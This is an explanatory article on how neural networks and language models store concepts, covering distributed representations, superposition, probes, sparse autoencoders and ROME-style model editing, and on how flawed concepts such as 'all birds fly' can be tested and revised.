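# How neural networks store a concept and revise it when it turns out to be flawed

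## What counts as a concept in a neural network, and as a flaw in one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets as the program works through examples. Neural networks recognise faces in photographs, translate between languages and compose the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT. These tasks require a network to treat different cases alike, for instance by responding to both a robin and a gull as birds. A stored way of grouping cases is a concept if the network applies it to new cases and it supports further conclusions about them, such as that a bird has feathers, hatches from an egg and will probably fly off if startled.

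Concepts can be wrong. A network or a child that has seen mostly robins, sparrows and gulls may come to treat flight as something all birds do, and so wrongly conclude that penguins fly. The correction has to change the answer about penguins while keeping the answer about robins right. This is hard in a neural network because it consists of millions or billions of numbers, most of which affect many different answers.

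### Weights and activations

A network consists of units in layers. While the network processes a case, each unit takes on a number, its activation. The first layer takes in the case in numerical form, such as the brightness of every point in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer. In between lie the hidden layers, several of them in a "deep" network. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly the first unit pushes the second one up or down. To arrive at its own activation, a unit multiplies each incoming number x by the weight w of its connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

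activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A single unit can classify whether an animal flies using two inputs. The first is 1 if the animal has feathers, and the second is 1 if it has flippers; otherwise they are 0. The unit outputs yes if the weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. With weights of 2 and 0, a robin and a penguin both have a sum of 2, so the unit wrongly classifies the penguin as flying too. Changing the second weight to −3 lowers the penguin's sum to −1 and leaves the robin's at 2. Corrections in a real network are seldom this simple, because its units aren't labeled and one weight usually affects many concepts.

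To find the weights, a training program compares the network's answer with the desired one and expresses the mismatch as a number, the training error. It then calculates which way to move each weight to lower that error, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats the process with the next examples.

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares the inside of such a model to a jury that sits in relays. Each layer is a fresh panel that reads the notes on a shared table, adds its own (some expert, some careless), and leaves. The last panel has to return a single verdict. The notes correspond to activations. Developers first train a language model on an enormous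 quantity of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to users' questions. The model's context is the text it has as input at a given moment, including the conversation so far.

A correction can therefore change either the weights or the activations. Fine-tuning on sentences about penguins changes the weights, and the change affects every later conversation until more training overwrites it. When a user types "penguins cannot fly", the sentence changes only the activations, and through them the answers, for as long as it remains in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists it as a real ability of current models, and lasting learning during use as one they lack. Chatbots that appear to remember last week's conversation usually do so because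 the software saved some notes and put them back into the context.

### Concepts, facts and standards

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concepts from facts. Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a fact, while the haiku is a concept, because its rules determine which poems count as haiku, including poems nobody has written yet. Correcting a wrong birth year means changing a single entry and a handful of consequences, such as Lincoln's age at death, but a wrong idea of the haiku leads to misjudgments about an open-ended range of poems, and no list of corrected cases can cover them all.

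Cognitive scientists use the word "concept" in two senses. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves it for a mental representation that refers to things in the world, and calls the information a thinker stores with it a "conception". That information includes typical properties, remembered examples and beliefs about causes. On this usage, someone who learns that penguins cannot fly keeps the same concept of a bird but improves the conception. In a network, the stored information is the part experimenters can get at, because it governs how the network sorts cases and what it infers, so "concept" has to cover it too. The entry also ties concepts to conscious deliberation. Whether networks have concepts in that stricter sense is a separate dispute, and researchers can study how networks group cases without settling it.

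Calling a concept flawed requires a standard outside the head or network that holds it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles. Many philosophers now favour theories of reference on which this person's concept still refers to arthritis, a disease of the joints, and the person is mistaken about it. The standard for penguins comes from zoology, and the standard for sonnets comes from literary convention. In some fields the standard is itself a matter of judgement, which makes flaws harder to establish.

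### Four kinds of flaw

"All birds fly" makes a concept too broad: the group of flying animals takes in the penguin, along with the ostrich and the kiwi.

A concept can also be too narrow. Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, gives the example of the ancient concept of a planet as a "wandering star" that moves against the fixed stars. This concept left out the Earth, Uranus and Neptune. It was also too broad, since it included the Sun and the Moon. The two faults often occur together.

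A concept can also go out of date without anyone having made a mistake. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, so a network trained only on earlier text will count it as the ninth planet.

The remaining kind of flaw, a concept based on the wrong property, is the hardest to notice. Suppose that nearly every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow. A network may learn to identify huskies by the snow, which works for those photographs but fails for a husky on a beach or another dog in a white field. Because the training error is low, the flaw doesn't show up during training. Queloz and Beckmann describe a real case, in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The model sorted them reliably, but the researchers found that it relied partly on actors' names, which happened to go with good or bad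 reviews in the data. Replacing one name with another often changed the model's classification. A property of this sort is called a shortcut, and shortcuts are one reason why some flawed concepts are hard to correct.

### What a revision has to achieve

Suppose that a network answers that penguins fly, and someone sets out to correct it. Four tests decide whether the revision has succeeded.

It must correct the wrong answers about penguins, however the question is worded, and about other flightless birds if the fault extended to them.

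A revision to a flawed concept must preserve the network's correct answers. A network that answered "no" to every question about flight would be right about penguins but wrong about robins. A less obvious failure is to stop classing penguins as birds, which repairs one concept by making another, that of a bird, too narrow. People show some of the same tendency to exclude untypical members. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people categorise untypical members of a group more slowly and less accurately.

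The change must also carry over to its consequences. If penguins cannot fly, then a penguin cannot escape a leopard seal by taking off, and a zoo does not need a net over its penguin pool. A network that has only learned to repeat the sentence "penguins cannot fly" may still miss both conclusions.

Finally, the revision must last through the rest of a long conversation if the correction is in the context, and through later training if it is in the weights.

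### Why a correct definition is weak evidence

It would be convenient to replace most of this testing by asking the network for a definition, as teachers often do with students. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains that this works well for teachers because people, at least, struggle to explain, predict and deal with hard cases consistently without the mental model those tasks require.

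Mancoridis and colleagues formalize the assumption behind the habit. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each of them 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. If F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, then a "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on S is identical to f*. Passing the keystone therefore proves that a person has the concept, but it proves the same of a language model only if models misunderstand in the ways people do. A model that passes but departs from f* elsewhere has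 "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 percent of the time at producing an example under certain conditions, and equally often at editing a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. When asked whether a given example fit the concept, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time. The published figure is 55 percent because it uses a doubled scale on which guessing scores 100. In the best-known example, GPT-4o explained correctly that an ABAB rhyme scheme needs the first and third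 lines to rhyme, completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

A further test asked models to generate examples and non-examples of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge their own answers. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Consistency did not guarantee correct use, since DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks.

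Some of these numbers should be treated with caution. The highest error rates in classification came from posts on an internet forum in which psychologists had judged whether the writer showed a given bias, a judgment on which reasonable people can disagree. The generation task used one answer per model and concept, often with side conditions (include dialogue, use the word "gravity"), so some failures may have little to do with the concept. There was also no human comparison group. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this last problem and notes that plenty of students memorise definitions they cannot apply. *Surprises from mathematics education research* (Edwards and Ward, 2004) supports this, documenting that students do not readily switch from their own picture of a mathematical concept to its formal definition. Mancoridis and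 colleagues answer with selected examples of errors that no person who understood the concept would make. These examples show that strange errors occur, but not how the models' error rates compare with people's.

Queloz and Beckmann raise the more basic objection that behaviour alone cannot show why a model fails. A wrong answer may come from a model that lacks the relevant machinery, or equally from one whose sound machinery goes unused, works on a garbled version of the case, or is overridden by cruder mechanisms. They cite work by Rai and colleagues on models that failed to balance parentheses, in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms already inside the models raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent. In the rhyme example, too, the model had some of the relevant machinery, since it could state the rule and spot the breach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses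 the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance to make the general point that a single test, passed or failed, does not prove whether a model has a capacity.

This is a good objection to the word "illusion", but the gap between defining a concept and using it remains, and it has since appeared in other material. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one set of stories the difference ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points, with a Llama model scoring 99.4 percent for recognition and 27.5 percent for use. On other sets the difference was small, and once it was reversed. Interventions recovered part of the loss, which is consistent with some of the competence being present but unused.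 The cause matters for revising a concept, because a missing concept calls for new learning, while one that is present but overridden may only need more influence on the output. In either case, a corrected definition is little evidence that the model will answer the next question about the penguin correctly.

### Votsis's comparison with science

Votsis asks whether scientists, who have revised flawed concepts for centuries, and neural network engineers can learn from each other's practices. He finds five similarities. Both groups often work in mathematical form, and both try out different relations between their variables. For both, success depends on having the right concepts or features, reshaping those that fit badly, and introducing new ones when reshaping fails. Scientists reshape a concept by contracting it, as when they stopped counting the Sun and the Moon as planets, or by expanding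 it, as when they began counting the Earth as one. In his view, splitting and merging concepts also consist of contracting and expanding them.

Votsis is more interested in the differences, because he sees each as a chance for one field to borrow from the other. Scientists tend to favour simple equations, while networks can express enormously complicated relations but do so wastefully, so scientists might accept more complexity and engineers might aim for less. Engineers also have automatic methods for picking out useful features, which scientists could imitate. Scientific concepts may turn out to refer to nothing, like caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Features avoid this problem because they are measurable by definition, although they can still measure the wrong thing. Engineers derive new features by preserving as much of the variation in the data as possible, and Votsis thinks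 they neglect the scientist's method of asking which things a feature ought to apply to. He proposes adding this method under the names "feature expansion" and "feature contraction".

The proposal fits the penguin well, since an over-broad idea of flying animals needs contraction. But Votsis mostly uses "feature" to mean a model's input variables, the columns of a data table, which practitioners select or recombine before or around training. He sets aside the units inside the network because he considers them harder to compare with concepts. A network, however, stores its concept of a bird in its weights and represents it in its activations, and removing a column from a table is different from changing what a trained network has stored. His claim that features cannot be empty also depends on treating them as input variables, because a pattern inside a network may not correspond to anything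 real. Ordinary training already expands and contracts groupings whenever it corrects a misclassified case, and Votsis offers no procedure that would do this better and no experiment. His description of the goal as a change in which cases fall under a concept still applies to networks. Whether a network can make that change cleanly depends on how it stores the concept.

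## How does a network store a concept?

Trained networks store a concept largely as a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a distributed representation and argued for it over the simpler local representation, in which each concept has its own unit, such as one for birds and another for penguins. With a local representation, an engineer could correct a concept by finding its unit and adjusting the connections. In trained networks, correcting one concept tends to disturb others, partly because concepts share units.

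### Patterns across many units

In a distributed representation, a pattern exists only while it is active. The weights can recreate it when a suitable cue arrives, but each weight helps to recreate many patterns, so no single place holds the memory of penguins. To store a new item, training changes many weights very slightly, each in the direction that supports the new pattern. These changes add up for the new pattern, but for an unrelated pattern some help and some hinder, so they mostly cancel out.

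When a network changes its weights to learn a fact about one concept, the change also affects concepts with similar patterns. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Its estimate that gorillas like onions rises too, because the patterns for the two apes have much in common. Researchers call this generalisation, and here it produces a sensible guess. The same mechanism does harm when it alters what the network has stored about unrelated facts, which researchers call interference.

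Suppose the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. It can learn this without forgetting that chimpanzees like them if its pattern for each ape has two parts, one shared by all apes and one specific to the species. The first lesson linked both parts of the chimpanzee's pattern to liking onions. The later lessons weaken the link from the shared part, but the link from the chimpanzee-specific part remains. By the same reasoning, a network can stop treating penguins as fliers and still treat robins as fliers only if its patterns for the two birds differ in some way.

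Hinton and colleagues also argued that distributed representations are efficient. In a network of a million units, each with ten thousand random connections, the chance that even one unit connects to a particular set of six others is one in a million. A spare unit with the right wiring for a new concept will therefore rarely exist, but a distributed representation doesn't need one because it stores the concept as a new pattern across existing units. Coarsely tuned units also encode a feature's value more precisely than finely tuned ones, because each value activates a different combination of units. For a feature with k dimensions, the accuracy of n units that each cover a zone of radius r grows in proportion to n × r^(k−1). With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the encoding 32 times as accurate. The advantage disappears when many features are present at once, since the combinations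 they activate become hard to tell apart.

The idea of one unit per concept came back in the 2010s, when researchers found units in image classifiers that seemed to respond to wheels, grass or the heads of cats. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews this evidence and finds it weak. He proposes that for part of a network to represent a concept, it must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating that part must change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions.

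Few units closely match a concept. Bau and colleagues compared the region of an image where a unit was active with the region people had marked as showing a concept, and divided the overlap by the combined area. They counted 4 percent or more as a match, and their best examples reached about 30 percent. In ResNet, a widely used image classifier, up to 37 units matched "airplane", while about three quarters of the concepts matched no unit. When the same group removed units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8 percent on average and by 50 percent in one extreme case. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class, and performance sometimes improved.

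The removal results are less decisive than Freiesleben suggests. If 37 units carry information about airplanes, losing one of them should do little damage even if the network relies on all 37. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable even though the network uses it. So the results count against one unit per concept, but they leave open whether a concept has a definite location of some other kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in language models. Removing a unit that responds to French text raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million weights by 8 percent, but that of a model with 6.9 billion weights by only 0.2 percent.

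### Directions and how to find them

The activations of a layer with a thousand units form a list of a thousand numbers, which is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of units, with so much of one, so much of another, and a negative amount of a third. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a property by how far the activations extend along such a direction:

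h ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + ρ₃w₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, ρ₁ is the degree to which the first property is present, and w₁ is that property's feature direction. A network with one unit per concept would be the special case in which each direction lies along a single unit.

Researchers usually find a feature direction by training a linear probe, a classifier that computes a single weighted sum of the activations, like the one inside a unit. To find a direction for birds, they collect the activations for many texts, some about birds and some not, and adjust the probe's weights until the sum is high for the bird texts and low for the rest. The resulting list of weights is the direction. A cruder method that often works as well is to subtract the average activations for the other texts from the average for the bird texts.

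A probe can find the wrong concept if its examples are poorly chosen. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange things in the data, a direction that appears to represent "basketball" may instead represent "orange". The probe has then learned a shortcut, like an image classifier that identifies an animal by the snow in the background.

A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read a wide range of properties even from networks with random, untrained weights, and an untrained network can hardly be using them. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations along the direction during a run and check whether the answers change as predicted. Kim and colleagues did this with image classifiers and found, for example, that one relied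 on gender to recognise aprons.

Even an intervention that changes the output can mislead researchers about which direction a network uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose a network has two activations. The first is 1 for birds and −1 for other animals, but no later layer reads it. The second drives the output but stays at 0 in ordinary use. The diagonal direction (1, 1) separates birds, at (1, 0), from other animals, at (−1, 0). To make a bird look like another animal, a researcher moves its activations along the diagonal until the two match in that direction, which takes the point from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes because the second activation is now −1, but the network never uses that activation to distinguish birds in ordinary use. Intervening is necessary to show that a network uses a direction, but further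 checks have to rule out effects like this one. Shi and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for accounts that predict the results of changes they were not fitted to.

### More features than dimensions

A space with a thousand dimensions can have only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent far more properties than that. Networks can store the extra properties by using directions that are almost at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

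The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. Let the features be "about birds", "about music" and "about tax", with directions of length 1 spread evenly around a circle:

- birds: w₁ = (1, 0)
- music: w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax: w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. A text about birds alone produces the activations (1, 0), so the readings are 1 for birds, −0.5 for music and −0.5 for tax. The two wrong readings are interference. Both are negative, so a unit that turns negative sums into zero removes them, and the network recovers three features from two numbers. Most units in modern networks roughly do this to negative sums.

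Problems arise when features occur together. A text about birds and music gives (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5, half their true strength. A text about all three topics gives (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them, so no method of reading could tell these two texts apart. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent most of the time. If two independent features each appear in one text out of a hundred, they appear together in one out of ten thousand.

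Interference also affects corrections. Adding w₁ to the activations to strengthen "birds" lowers the readings for music and tax by 0.5 each. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) states more generally that modifying one feature inevitably perturbs others that share its directions.

Some interference is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. In the example this minimum is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which the even spread around the circle achieves (six ordered pairs at 0.25 each). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the lower limit on the largest single overlap is only about 0.03. But each feature's squared overlaps with the 9,999 others add up to at least 9 on average, nine times the square of its own signal. The network can still work as long as only a few features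 are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress a set of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this to compressing a file with some loss of quality, since the extra capacity comes with some distortion.

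The toy networks show that training can produce superposition. Counting the features of a real language model is harder, because nobody has a complete list of them. Superposition can also make features hard to detect with a linear probe. Suppose a single activation stores one feature as a positive number and another as a negative number. When both features are rare, a unit that ignores negative numbers reads the first almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe accounts for only half of the first feature's variation, however rare the two features are. A poor probe result therefore does not prove that the network lacks the concept.

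### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

A probe needs a concept that somebody has already named. To find features without a list, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It works in two steps:

z = f(Uh + b), then ĥ = Dz + c

The first step turns the activations h into a much longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents. The second step uses the latents to compute ĥ, an approximate copy of h. Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the constants b and c so that ĥ is close to h while only a few latents are active at a time. Each column of D is then a candidate feature direction, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that most activate its latent. Early autoencoders produced latents for many features, including DNA sequences and legal language. Developers soon applied the method to some of the largest models of the time.

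The claim that these latents are the network's own features is much less certain than it first seemed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as in real text. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a respectable result. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the best recovered 43 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Autoencoders are most likely to miss rare concepts, where flaws are likely to occur.

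Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models with one component frozen at, or held close to, random values. If the standard tests measured the discovery of features, these versions should have done badly. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for full autoencoders on how well a description predicts a latent's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's answers. Shi and colleagues point out that training still adjusted the other components, and that an autoencoder with frozen random directions did markedly worse than a trained one on a separate test, which involved controlling a well-understood mechanism in GPT-2. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against several popular scores than against autoencoders as a method.

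Another autoencoder failure can make a sound concept look flawed. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" encoded its first letter instead. This "absorption" occurs because the training goal rewards using fewer active latents. Similarly, an autoencoder could have a "bird" latent that doesn't activate on penguins because a "penguin" latent already covers them. A researcher might then conclude that the network doesn't classify penguins as birds, when the fault is in the autoencoder. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested groups of latents and reduced the absorption rate on the first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05.

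Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), trained probes on 113 datasets and found that well-built ordinary probes matched probes on latents, even in settings that had seemed to favour latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language. A simple difference of averages scored 84.5 with the original activations and 42.3 with latents, although the two versions intervened at different layers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering. After comparing 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the task and in the strength of the methods that autoencoders were compared with. For a concept that already has a name, such as "bird", an ordinary probe or a difference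 of averages is the better tool to try first. Autoencoders remain useful for exploring what else a network may represent.

Judging an autoencoder by how much of the activations it reproduces is also a problem, because it could reproduce nine tenths of a concept's representation and still miss the part that governs the model's answers. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's representation of a concept into a small component, closely tied to the words the model could go on to produce, and the remainder. The small component made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variation. When the researchers swapped it for the matching component of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, the other concept appeared there in 5 percent.

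### Curved features

Some concepts don't fit on a straight line from "less" to "more", which is the shape the methods so far assume for every feature. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and the months likewise. When they replaced a model's position in that plane with another, its answers to two sets of questions changed to match, so the model was using the circle to produce them. *Spectral Superposition* suggests that the days might share a plane because the model has to represent that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday, and a circle expresses this order directly. On this view, some overlap between features stores the relations between concepts, whereas in the toy models, overlap was an unwanted result of limited space.

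Shi and colleagues caution that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several ordinary features that tend to occur together. They also describe a model that tracks a character count along a curve in a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder splits such a curve into many short pieces and gives each piece a latent. Editing a single direction to revise a concept could therefore move Wednesday but leave Tuesday and Thursday in place, which would correct one entry and damage the order.

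### Feed-forward layers as memories

Activations vanish once the network has finished with a text, so whatever lasts must be in the weights. Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word to another. Feed-forward layers process each word's activations separately, with two matrices of weights:

k = f(W₁h), then output = Wk

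The output is a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one entry of k. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating the layer as a memory. Each row of W₁ acts as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the corresponding column of W is the value that the layer adds when the pattern occurs. For a sample of keys, they looked up the texts that activated each key most strongly, and people could identify recurring patterns in those texts. The patterns were mostly of wording in the lower layers and more often of meaning in the upper layers. The values in the upper layers tended to favour words that could plausibly come next.

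Any given text matches many keys to some degree, so the output is a blend of many values. The memory is therefore distributed, but it has a structure that an editor can try to use.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix W in one layer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. They meant it mainly as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. ROME treats the whole list k as one key and the product Wk as the value that the layer retrieves for it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) traces the idea that any matrix can serve as this kind of associative memory to work by Anderson and by Kohonen in 1972.

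Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", scrambled the representation of the subject so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring certain early and middle feed-forward layers at the last word of the subject brought the answer back most strongly.

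Suppose that the new answer is to be Rome. The key k is the list of activations that enters W at the last word of "Space Needle". Gradient descent then searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it. It remains to find new weights Ŵ that return v for k and disturb everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use, and let the columns of V be their values. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) sets out the problem as follows:

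minimise ‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵk = v

If W already fits the old pairs as well as a matrix can, the solution has the form Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Here C = KKᵀ records how strongly the entries of the keys vary and how they vary together (loosely, their covariance), and Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. ROME estimates C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Putting the form into the condition Ŵk = v gives v = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk. Since (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number, one can divide by it to find Λ, and the new weights are:

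Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k shows that the edit works. The factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves Ŵk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

For any other key q, the same multiplication gives:

Ŵq = Wq + r(v − Wk), where r = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The number r is the fraction of the change at k that also applies to q. It is 1 for k itself and 0 for a key that has no overlap with C⁻¹k. A key with r between 0 and 1 receives part of the correction meant for k.

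A small example with birds shows the effect. Each key has two entries, the first for being a bird and the second for diving after fish. The value is a single score, which means "flies" when it is above zero. The old weights are (1, 0), so every bird scores 1, and the edit should lower the penguin's score to −1. The first entry varies much more than the second across the keys in use, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then changes the weights to (0.8, −1.8). Without C, it would treat both entries alike and change the weights to (0, −1).

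| Bird | Key | Score before | After the edit | After an edit that ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Robin | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Puffin | (1, 0.5) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Because of C, most of the change falls on the entry that other keys seldom use, and the robin keeps nearly all of its score. The score for the puffin, which both dives and flies, ends up on the wrong side of zero either way. Weights of 2 and −3 would give the right answer for all three birds, but ROME protects existing knowledge only on average, through C, and puffins contribute very little to that average.

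Real keys have thousands of entries and overlap less, so a single edit usually does little visible damage. But according to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a series of edits with the original ROME could make a model collapse. A corrected version, r-ROME, prevents the sudden collapse, but performance on other tasks still declines slowly as edits accumulate. Each edit also works in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing both takes two edits. A later section examines another weakness, how far an edit reaches a fact's other consequences.

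### Where a fact is and where editing works

*Memory in Large Language Models* credits the ROME experiments with proving that models store facts in local modules that can be edited. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, cast doubt on that conclusion. For many individual facts, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer with how well an edit at that layer worked, and found almost no relationship. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had shown little importance, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

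This is less surprising given the algebra above, which doesn't require W to have held the old fact. Any matrix with a usable key can be edited to return a new value for it, and if that value is strong enough, it will override the old answer in the later layers, wherever that answer came from. The Mamba study illustrates how general the procedure is by applying ROME to several different matrices in a model that is not a transformer. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override an answer, while causal tracing shows which activations carry the answer as the model computes it. Neither result shows where the weights store the fact. The view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories remains a useful description of what these layers compute, but there is less support for using it to decide where to make a correction.

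The objection matters in practice for flawed concepts because an edit that overrides an answer leaves the old mechanism in place, and a question that reaches that mechanism by another route may still bring out the old answer. ROME's experiments also concerned single facts about named subjects. Meng and colleagues state that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which is closer to what a concept such as "multiple of four" requires.

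### A network with separate concept vectors

In all the networks described so far, the same weights hold knowledge of many concepts. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, a network that keeps part of each concept separate, in a vector of only 20 numbers. The network receives this vector as input alongside the image.

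The network has two modules. The task-solving module takes 2,048 visual features that a pretrained ResNet has extracted from a photograph and passes them through layers of 100 units to produce a yes-or-no answer. The concept-abstraction module turns the concept vector into numbers between 0 and 1, one for each visual feature and for each of the 100 units in the next two layers. The network multiplies each feature or unit by its number, so the concept vector controls how much each one contributes to the answer. With the vector for "apple", the network answers whether the photograph shows an apple. With the vector for "lifeboat", it uses the same weights to answer whether the photograph shows a lifeboat.

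The vectors start out random. Training alternates between using gradient descent to adjust the weights of both modules, with the vectors fixed, and using it to adjust the vectors, with the weights fixed. Half of the examples pair an image with its own concept and half with a wrong one. Guo and colleagues trained 30 such networks on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on new images ranged from 86 to 100 percent across categories, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

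In the full-sized network, the 20 numbers hold less of a concept than their name suggests. When Guo and colleagues left the vectors at their random starting values and trained only the weights, accuracy was still 94.4 percent, about two points lower than with trained vectors. A random vector contains no information about apples, so here it can only have served as an address for knowledge in the weights. Training puts more of the concept into the vector when the weights have less room for it. With a single layer in each module, accuracy was 79.3 percent with random vectors and 95.4 percent with trained ones.

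Trained vectors do have a meaningful arrangement. In networks trained on a smaller collection with 100 categories, the vectors clustered into groups such as people, trees, fruit and furniture. Guo and colleagues used this arrangement to pass a concept from one network to another. A "teacher" network learned all 100 categories and a "student" learned 99. A third network learned to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's, using the categories they shared, and then translated the vector for the category the student lacked. Across 100 such pairs, the student recognised the missing category with an average accuracy of 73 percent, without any change to its weights. In similar tests, networks that used vectors derived from word statistics reached 75 percent on a category left out of training, and those that used vectors derived from people's similarity judgements reached 70 percent.

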